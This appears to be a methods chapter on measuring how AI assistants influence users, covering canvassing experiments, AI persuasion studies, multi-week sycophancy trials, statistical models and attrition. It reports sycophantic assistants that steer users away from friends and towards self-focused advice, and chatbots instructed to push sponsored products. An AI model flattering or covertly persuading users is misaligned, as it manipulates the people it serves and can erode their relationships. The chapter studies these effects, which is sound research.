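Without correction, four of the five results would count as significant because their p-values are below 0.05. Under Holm–Bonferroni, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by five, the next with 0.05 divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. Here that is the p-value for the donation, so only the repair intention and the message remain significant. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the threshold is one fifth of 0.05 for the smallest p-value, two fifths for the next, and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that meets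 its threshold and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. Here, every result except the die roll is significant.

The stricter method suits a claim that an assistant makes people less likely to apologise, because a single false positive could mislead developers and the public. The more lenient method suits an early search through many outcomes for effects worth testing again. Neither method can correct for outcomes that researchers measured but never reported, so the preregistered plan should list every outcome they will measure.

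## What persuasion research contributes

Political scientists were measuring the effects of conversations long before chatbots could hold them, by studying campaigners who knocked on strangers' doors. They had to find ways to compare similar groups of people when most were not home, to ask about attitudes without revealing the purpose of the study, and to reach the same people again months later. Researchers studying AI have adopted many of their methods. But campaigners try to move people in a known direction, as do the models in most AI persuasion experiments. An ordinary assistant talking to a user who has fallen out with a friend has not been given a direction, so its influence is harder to measure.

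### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The best-known precedent is the experiment reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Two years earlier, a study in *Science* had suggested that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on opinions about gay marriage. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts how the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found problems when they tried to repeat the study. The journal retracted it after its first author admitted to falsifying some of the details. Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment with the organisation whose campaigners had featured in the retracted study.

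Soon after Miami-Dade County in Florida passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, campaigners who feared a backlash went door to door talking to voters. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, then encouraged them to see a parallel with the lives of transgender people. The conversations lasted about ten minutes.

Broockman and Kalla invited 68,378 registered voters to an online opinion survey that appeared unrelated to the campaign. They randomly assigned the 1,825 who answered to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling, giving members of the same household the same topic. The campaigners found 501 of them at home. Those 501 received email invitations to further rounds of the survey after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. Each round had dozens of questions, only a few of them about transgender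 people. The last round had 385 respondents.

People who had discussed transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a standard rating scale than people who had discussed recycling. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The two groups still differed on the main index of attitudes after three months.

The evidence on support for the law is weaker. The first two follow-ups found no difference between the groups. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question and filed their reasons before the third survey. The groups then differed by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3, and by 0.30 points at three months. The three-month result was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in the expected direction alone.

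### What each part of the design is for

The recycling chat was a *placebo conversation*, which resembles the real one but leaves out the content that researchers expect to have an effect. In door-to-door research, its main use is to identify which people in the comparison group would have opened the door. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives an example in which a conversation changes support for a policy by 5 percentage points, but campaigners reach only 20% of the people on their list. The difference between everyone on the list and everyone in an untouched comparison group is then only 1 point, and detecting it takes about 80,000 survey responses. With a placebo, the researchers can limit the comparison to people who came to the door. They then need about 3,200 such people, which means trying to reach 16,000.

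Most participants in an online AI study do have the conversation, so researchers save less by using a placebo conversation. The placebo still helps keep the groups alike. If one group has to describe a painful quarrel and the other goes straight to the final questions, people with the worst quarrels may drop out of the first group. A better design has everyone name a quarrel before random assignment, then has half discuss it and half discuss a holiday.

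Measuring attitudes beforehand makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences that existed at the start. If the first and last answers have a correlation of ρ, adjusting for the first removes a share ρ² of the variance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d, a study then needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²) / d²

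Combining answers to several questions into an index raises ρ. In a study of attitudes to abortion, Broockman and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.5 for single questions and 0.9 for an index. The table shows the difference this makes.

| Effect (d) | No earlier measurement | One question (ρ = 0.5) | An index (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 230 | 170 | 45 |
| 0.13 | 930 | 700 | 180 |
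| 0.08 | 2,450 | 1,840 | 470 |
| 0.04 | 9,800 | 7,400 | 1,900 |

An effect of 0.26 is about what Cheng and colleagues found for repair intention in their live experiment. A correlation of 0.9 is probably too high to expect for a quarrel, because willingness to apologise may change by the hour, whereas views on abortion are settled. At ρ = 0.7, researchers would still need only about half as many people.

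The apparently unrelated survey is a defence against demand effects. If a long survey arrives from a university a week later, with the relevant questions scattered through it, people are less likely to connect it with the conversation. To test whether surveying people repeatedly produces false effects, Broockman and colleagues applied the full design to conversations about abortion in Los Angeles. They found no effect, and the confidence intervals ruled out an increase in support of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. If participants had been answering to please the campaigners, attitudes should have appeared to shift. This is reassuring, although people may be more willing to give researchers the answers they want about an apology than about abortion.

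Taking a first survey can also affect how people respond later. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that it may make participants pay more attention to a topic when it comes up later, and that people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them. A researcher could check for these effects by giving the first survey to only some participants.

### Smaller effects in later experiments

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three more experiments, with 230 campaigners and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The table compares them with the Miami experiment. The first column of effects includes everyone who came to the door or answered the phone, even if they refused to talk. The second column estimates the effect on those who gave their opinion.

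| Experiment and conversation | Effect on everyone reached (d) | Effect on those who began talking (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Miami: transgender people, personal stories and a video | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Experiment 1: unauthorised immigrants, stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 1: unauthorised immigrants, arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Experiment 2: transgender people, stories and a video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
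| Experiment 2: transgender people, video only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Experiment 3: transgender people, stories by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The method worked again, but its effect was at most half as large as before. Kalla and Broockman had expected weaker results in Experiment 2 because the local organisations had less practice with long conversations. First results also tend to be larger than later ones because a small experiment is more likely to produce a significant result when chance has exaggerated its effect. The Miami experiment reached only 501 people.

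In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti‐Carceral Attitudes?*, Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens found that, a week after the conversation, deep canvassing had increased support for sending fewer people to jail. The effects did not hold up well after participants saw an opposing message, or after six months.

Researchers also changed their minds about why the conversations worked. The Miami campaigners asked voters to draw on their own experience of being judged, but in Experiment 2 a video about a transgender woman worked about as well without that step. Kalla and Broockman emphasised listening without judgement. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) then tested this separately in video calls with 1,485 people. Telling a story about an undocumented immigrant reduced prejudice for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the speaker but didn't persuade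 them any more. So if an assistant changes its users, its warmth may not be the reason, even if users mention it.

Researchers studying quarrels should plan for small effects. Trained campaigners trying to change people's minds had effects of 0.04 to 0.16 when researchers measured those effects days or months later. A team that expects one chat with an assistant to have an effect of 0.3 a month later will probably recruit too few people. Survey results can also be a poor guide to what happens in the field. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a campaign in Texas during the 2024 presidential election that mostly failed to raise confidence in elections, although similar messages had produced large effects in survey experiments.

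### From campaigners to chatbots

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories they had not discussed also fell.

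*Science* later attached a notice to the article, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to Phelan, other people had trouble reproducing some of the figures, and Costello and colleagues found that they had inconsistently applied their criteria for including participants. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than it first seemed. Costello and colleagues have since released a correction archive of the data. Another experiment found that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

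Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, built explicitly on the doorstep research. In an experiment with 5,198 people, they compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements about immigration and measured attitudes immediately and later. They also distinguished getting people to engage with a message, a step that paid experiments usually skip, from getting them to accept it.

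Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled people in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. An active control group also gave two ratings but chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic in between, and comparing this group with the others ruled out regression to the mean.

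| Persuader | Effect compared with the control chat (points) | AI's lead over this group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn a £1,000 prize. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

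### The number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

They attribute the AI's advantage to *claim density*, the number of checkable statements in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% when only accurate claims were counted. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, as the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with how much they felt their partner had lied or made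 things up (r = 0.05).

The restriction experiment is good evidence that length and speed together matter, but weaker evidence that the number of claims does, because the restriction reduced words, speed and claims at once. The number of claims also does not easily explain why the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI, since the published figures imply that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and the AI made 12. Claims did predict persuasion better than word count when Hackenburg and colleagues analysed both together, but nobody has varied the number of claims while holding length constant.

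In the doorstep studies, by contrast, arguments without stories had almost no effect. This may not contradict the AI results, because the settings differ in many ways. The campaigners spoke for a few minutes to people who had not asked for a conversation, and the first survey came days later, while participants in the AI experiments gave their ratings as soon as the chat ended.

Claim density probably explains little when a user discusses a quarrel with a friend, because the assistant knows only what the user has told it about the friend and so has few checkable facts to offer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the conversations from which people felt they had learned most also changed opinions most (r = 0.87), but information did not drive signatures in the same way. Researchers should still keep replies about equally long when comparing two assistants. If the flattering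 one writes three paragraphs and the neutral one writes three lines, the difference in length could produce an effect that looks like it came from flattery.

### Donations, and what was left months later

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, with 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

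The fundraisers usually speak to people, but here they had to type each message from scratch because the researchers had disabled pasting. The AI was better at raising money by text from strangers who were paid to take part, but this doesn't show that it would beat a fundraiser in the street.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people repeated their ratings five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

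Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. That is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained reflect real changes of mind, but the other 11 could have been real changes that faded or answers that were never quite sincere.

Broockman and Kalla took their first measurement three days after the conversations in Miami, so their finding that the effects lasted at least three months does not show that an AI's influence fades faster than a campaigner's. If most of a conversation's effect disappears overnight, Broockman and Kalla would have missed the loss, while Hackenburg and colleagues would have recorded it as decay.

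A short-lived effect can still have lasting results if people act before it fades. Save the Children kept the money that participants gave. Someone who has just fallen out with a friend may decide that evening whether to apologise, and the friend may have stopped waiting for an apology by the time the assistant's influence wears off.

### When nobody has chosen a direction

In all these experiments, someone decided beforehand what participants should come to believe or do. This *directed influence* makes measurement easier, because researchers know which question to ask and which change would count as success. They can also choose the instructions that work best. An ordinary assistant's influence is usually *unprompted*, and may come from its tone, which facts it mentions first, or its habit of agreeing.

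Telling a chatbot to persuade can have a large effect on what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose among products, one in five of which was sponsored. When the sponsored products only got better placement on a search page, people chose them 22.4% of the time, about as often as by chance. With better placement in a chat, the figure was 4.4 points higher, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, people chose sponsored products 55.5% of the time, even with a visible label and a warning that some products were being promoted.

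Charitable giving shows a similar contrast. An AI instructed to raise money for Save the Children increased donations by 21 points, but in the study by Maier and colleagues, discussing a gift with ChatGPT as an adviser made no significant difference. The studies used different charities, models and sums, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. Even so, researchers should not use results from an AI fundraiser to predict how an AI adviser would affect giving.

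Writing assistants provide some of the best evidence that an AI can change opinions without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that offered to finish their sentences, which the researchers had configured to favour one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards. Because the researchers had chosen the assistant's bias, they knew which direction of change to look for.

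The process may be hard for writers to notice. Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the suggestions took up much of the effort that writers would otherwise have put into thinking of their own ideas, yet they felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A user who has an assistant draft a message to the friend may likewise accept the assistant's version of the quarrel without debating it.

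Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, looked for distortions without assigning the AI a side. They collected political paragraphs from 2,939 writers, with and without AI help, and had 11,091 readers judge what the writers were like. With AI help, the writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text. The study measured impressions of the writers, not changes in them, but its method is well suited to studying unprompted influence because the researchers compared text with and without AI on many qualities to see which ones changed.

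Less is known about ordinary conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues write that everyday exchanges with chatbots can shift people's political views, citing research by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that were not told to persuade. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues fixed the assistant's verdict but did not tell the assistant to change the user's mind, so the experiment falls between ordinary conversation and deliberate persuasion.

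### Adapting the design

Most of the design of doorstep persuasion experiments also works when attitudes could shift in either direction. Researchers can still measure attitudes before the conversation, ask several questions about each one, assign conversations at random and follow up through a separate survey. But they need to replace the one-tailed tests with two-tailed tests, because an assistant might make people either more willing to apologise or less willing. A two-tailed test needs about 27% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect.

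In a persuasion experiment, the ideal control is a chat with the same assistant about a neutral topic, such as holidays, because it isolates the effect of the persuasion. But if an assistant also influences people through its tone, the control group will be exposed to that influence too. If constant approval makes users a little more self-centred whatever they discuss, for example, both groups would change and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Adding a third group that talks to a plainer assistant, or to none, would reveal it.

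Averages can also hide an assistant's influence when it goes along with the way each user already leans. The table gives invented scores for willingness to apologise, before a conversation and a week later, for people with low, middle and high starting scores.

| Score before | After a chat about holidays | After an assistant that echoes the user | After an assistant that moderates the user |
|---|---|---|---|
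| 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

If equal numbers of people started at each level, all three groups average 4.5 afterwards, so a comparison of means finds no effect of either assistant. Yet one has kept people near where they began and the other has drawn them together. Researchers can detect this by fitting the following equation, where X is the score before the conversation minus its average, and T is 1 for people who discussed the quarrel and 0 for those who discussed a holiday:

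later score = a + bX + cT + eTX

The coefficient b describes how closely later scores follow earlier ones without the assistant, so it accounts for regression to the mean. The coefficient c is the average effect, which is zero in this example. The new term, e, is +0.2 for the assistant that echoes and −0.2 for the one that moderates. With a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an e of that size. Conlon and Schwardmann used similar reasoning when they measured the gap between people with opposite leanings.

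An assistant might also move people in directions unrelated to their starting scores. If it raises half of users by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average stays the same but the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 2.24. Detecting that increase would take roughly 630 people in each group, assuming normally distributed scores.

Researchers could instead use the transcripts to record which way the assistant leaned in each conversation, then check whether users moved the same way. But the assistant's leaning depends partly on the user, since people who behaved well are likely to get more approval and may have had less reason to apologise. To get around this, researchers could have an ordinary assistant, with no instruction to flatter or disapprove, write two replies to each user's opening message and show the user one at random. Where one reply sided with the user more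 than the other, chance decided which the user saw, so any later difference in willingness to apologise is an effect of the reply.

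## Following people for weeks and months

Researchers use "longitudinal" for two kinds of study that need different designs. One kind follows users after a single conversation. After one flattering conversation about the cancelled birthday dinner, for example, a user may feel less sorry that evening but still ring the friend at the weekend. The other kind follows users through repeated conversations, because someone who takes every quarrel to the same assistant for a year might lose the habit of apologising.

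### One conversation or many

In a *persistence* study, people have one conversation and researchers measure them again days, weeks or months later. In an *accumulation* study, people have many conversations and researchers measure whether the effect grows. A simple model connects the two. Suppose each conversation lowers willingness to apologise by a standard deviations, and a share r of the effect survives until the next conversation. After n conversations, the total effect is:

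a × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If a is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the effect levels off at about 0.2 after five conversations. If r is 0.9, it reaches 0.72 after twelve and is still growing. The effects of real conversations may not add up this way. Users might get used to flattery, so that each conversation affects them less than the one before, or they might come to want more of it.

The table compares people who use a flattering assistant for three weeks with people who use a neutral one. It gives invented differences in their willingness to apologise, in standard deviations.

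| Path | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 | The novelty wears off |
| Plateau | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Later conversations only maintain the early effect |
| Build-up | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | Each conversation adds a little |
| Delayed onset | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | Nothing shows until users have a fresh quarrel |

A single survey at the end of week three would measure −0.3 in every case. Adding a survey after week one would identify decay and plateau, but telling build-up from delayed onset would take a large study, because −0.1 and 0 are so close. Researchers therefore need a measurement before the first conversation, at least three during the study, and another a month or more after the last conversation to see what remains.

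The weekly surveys should fall on days without a conversation, so that they measure any accumulated effect rather than the passing effect of a chat that has just ended. Researchers could also have some participants use the neutral assistant until the final day and then talk to the flattering one for the first time. If they end up as unwilling to apologise as people who have had three weeks of flattery, the effect of flattery has not accumulated.

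### What remains after one conversation

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people answered the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. The second time, a week after the first, they discussed each dilemma with GPT-4o before answering. The model argued from moral rules with half the participants and from consequences with the rest. Two weeks later, everyone answered again without an AI. The researchers scored the answers separately for concern with rules and concern with consequences.

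Immediately after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in concern with rules and 0.98 in concern with consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. About two fifths of the first difference and a quarter of the second had disappeared, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. The study had no group without AI, but each group partly served as a comparison for the other. Concern with rules rose only among people whose assistant had argued from rules, so answering the dilemmas repeatedly can't explain the rise.

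The lasting effect may have been narrower than a change in moral outlook. Participants had discussed all 20 dilemmas, and some may have remembered their conclusions about each one. Using new dilemmas at the follow-up would show whether people had adopted a principle or only remembered some of their earlier answers.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up on people's actions instead of their judgements. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. The model had also given the control group advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. The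 16-point difference is a better guide than the 75.6% to what was special about personal advice, though advice about gardening is not closely comparable to advice about a marriage.

People followed advice on serious matters almost as readily. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the model suggested. But this doesn't show that the advice changed them, since a user whom the assistant tells to ring a friend may have been about to ring anyway. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports and counted any advice people followed, whether to apologise to someone or to take up running.

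The other outcomes concerned well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies (a difference of −0.09). By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to +0.04).

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether sycophancy has cumulative effects. It was the fourth of five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States.

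In study 1, 228 people described a personal situation and rated what kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They put more weight on emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) when the support would come from a person. The source made no significant difference for practical advice. In study 2, 391 people discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. They rated the sycophantic one higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), which people mainly look for from those close to them, but not on practical advice.

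The 592 participants in study 3 named someone they would normally turn to, then talked to one of the two assistants. After talking to the sycophantic one, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The 500 people in study 5 tried three assistants, and most preferred the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

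Study 4 followed 1,364 people for three weeks. In three of the groups, each person had 12 conversations with either a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers gave a fourth group no AI. Participants chose from 16 topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Each conversation had at least seven turns, and the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

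| Outcome | Role in the plan | d | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | Primary | 0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | Primary | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | Primary | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Primary | 0.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Exploratory | −0.20 | Yes |
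| Time spent with other people | Not primary | −0.03 | No |

People in both groups still leaned towards asking friends and family, but this leaning was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale after sycophantic conversations. The difference appeared early and then plateaued. Participants' sense that the assistant understood them, however, built up over the weeks, and it rose faster in the sycophantic group.

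Average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to examine satisfaction, but not as a main hypothesis, so another study should test it as one before anyone relies on the result. The comparison also can't show whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it.

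None of the four primary outcomes measured how participants treated other people. The closest was intellectual humility, which includes readiness to admit that one may be wrong, and it did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was less prosocial and more focused on the user, and that users were more inclined to act on it. If they did act on it, friends and relatives may have noticed effects that the surveys missed. Satisfaction may have been lower because users came away blaming the people they had discussed, but the team's separate study of 1,099 people found no increase in blame after a single conversation.

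### Voice, warmth and memory

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. Every condition involved a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that using one has no effect. Social interaction is the closest of the four outcomes to prosocial behaviour, but people can socialise often without treating others well.

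*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a model encouraged a relationship with its user. It used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Scaling the vector from −1 to +1 produced five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to warm and intimate. The method suits long studies because users find it hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models that relied on prompts shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model. But warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

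In the accumulation study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew. After four weeks, people who had used the warmer versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future.

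In a separate persistence study, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 people a single session and contacted them again about a month later. They found no significant effect of warmth on interest in AI companionship. The contrast with the four-week study suggests that the effect needs repeated conversations, but they did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. People in the four-week study also answered just after their last conversation, while the others had gone about a month without one. A single chat with the warmer versions might have had the same effect, which then faded before the follow-up.

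Kirk and colleagues also had participants in the four-week study discuss moral dilemmas each week, as well as whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. These tasks could show whether repeated conversations change moral judgement or giving, but the researchers left the results for a separate paper.

Akbulut and colleagues studied personalised models by having people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the AI drew on earlier conversations, another on a questionnaire, and a third on no personal information. They report that participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose model used the questionnaire. But every participant talked to an AI, so the drop might have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships, or from answering the same questions twice.

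| Study | Conversations | Moral or prosocial outcomes | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | One session, two-week follow-up | Answers to moral dilemmas | – |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | None specifically | Following advice, mood, well-being |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, study 4 | 12 over three weeks | Intellectual humility, at most | Sources of advice, social satisfaction, feeling understood |
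| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | None | Loneliness, social interaction, dependence, problematic use |
| Kirk and colleagues | Weekdays for four weeks | Moral dilemmas and donations, not yet reported | Attachment, emotional and social health, beliefs about AI |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five, on consecutive days | None | Closeness to the AI, sharing personal information, comfort asking for advice |

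The best evidence about moral judgement over time comes from a small study of a single session, while the large trials of repeated use mostly measured well-being and feelings about the AI. Nobody has published a trial that tracks people's willingness to apologise over weeks of conversations.

### Reading change over time

Suppose a researcher does run that trial and measures everyone each week. A common model for the results is:

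Y_it = β₀ + β₁G_i + β₂t + β₃G_i t + u_i + ε_it

Y_it is the score of person i at time t. G is 1 for the flattering assistant and 0 for the neutral one, and t counts weeks from the first measurement. β₁ is the difference between the groups at the first measurement, and β₂ is the weekly change in the neutral group. The *group-by-time coefficient*, β₃, is how much the difference between the groups changes each week. The term u_i allows each person to score consistently high or low, and ε is the remaining variation in scores.

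Akbulut and colleagues used this kind of statistical model to analyze how willing people were to take the AI's advice. At the first session, people whose AI used the questionnaire scored 0.39 points lower than people whose AI had no personal information. The gap shrank by 0.05 points per session (the group-by-time coefficient), to about 0.19 points by the fifth session (0.39 − 4 × 0.05).

The assistant can have an effect even when the group-by-time coefficient, β₃, is zero. If measurement starts after week one, the plateau in the table of invented paths has a β₃ of zero because the groups differ by the same amount throughout, and the effect appears in β₁ instead. Fitting a straight line can also hide when the change happened. For the invented figures, the fitted slope is −0.10 a week for build-up and −0.15 for delayed onset, so an effect that appears only in the last week looks like a faster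 build-up. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the growth in sadness came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. It may reflect the coming farewell more than attachment that grew steadily over four weeks.

Statistically significant effects can be very small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) evaluated Flourish, a well-being app for students. Its group-by-time coefficients showed loneliness improving by 0.05 points and belonging by 0.06 points per unit of time, relative to the comparison group. The standardised coefficients were only 0.03 and 0.04. Both improvements were in how students felt, not in how they treated others.

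Measuring the same people repeatedly makes estimates more precise, but by less than adding the same number of observations from new people would. Kirk and colleagues, for example, had 37,556 ratings of how engaging the model was, from 1,996 people. As with averaging several different measures, the gain is small when the ratings are closely correlated. If any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.7, averaging three reduces the variance by 20%, and averaging twelve reduces it by about 28%. An analyst who treated each person's twelve ratings as coming from twelve people would get a standard error about a third of its true size, and would find many effects that aren't there. The term u_i in the model guards against this error.

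Repeated questions can also change people. Someone who reports every week on how satisfying their friendships are may start to watch for disappointments. If all the groups answer the same surveys, this affects them equally. In study 4 by Ibrahim and colleagues, the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, while the others also answered questions after each session and each week. A comparison with that group therefore combines the effects of talking to an AI, thinking about 12 personal problems and answering many more questions. A group that completes all the surveys and writes about the same problems without an AI would separate the effect of talking to an AI from the other two.

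### People who leave

The longer a study runs, the more people drop out before researchers can measure the outcome. This is called *attrition*, and it can undo the benefit of random assignment. If people who find flattery irritating quit the group using a sycophantic AI, those who remain will be unusually fond of flattery.

Researchers usually check whether similar shares of each group dropped out. In study 4, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in attrition (χ² = 2.05, p = .36). Those figures fit a test of three groups, so the test probably compared only the three groups that used an AI. In those groups, 15.7% of participants did not finish all 12 sessions, while 10% of the group without AI did not complete both surveys.

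Two groups with equal dropout rates can also lose different kinds of people. For example, one might lose its most stubborn members and the other its busiest. Comparing the early answers of people who left with those of people who stayed helps, but only if enough people left. In the study by Teng and colleagues, six of 53 participants missed the follow-up. Their initial ratings did not differ significantly from the others', but with only six people, a difference had to be at least about 1.2 standard deviations for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

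Some researchers, including Akbulut and colleagues, analyze only the people who finish the study. *Intention-to-treat* analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, however little they used the assistant, but researchers still have to deal with missing answers. Ibrahim and colleagues used a statistical method that assumes the answers they collected can account for who is missing. If people left because of something the researchers never measured, such as a quarrel that got worse, the estimate can still be wrong.

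*Bounds* show how wrong an estimate could be when some people don't answer. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a flattering assistant and 100 to a neutral one, and ask a month later whether they have apologised. They get answers from 80 people in the flattering group and 90 in the neutral group.

| What the researcher does about missing people | Flattering | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
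| Ignores them | 32 of 80 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | −10 points |
| Assumes no missing flattered user apologised and every missing neutral user did | 32 of 100 | 55 of 100 | −23 points |
| Assumes the reverse | 52 of 100 | 45 of 100 | +7 points |
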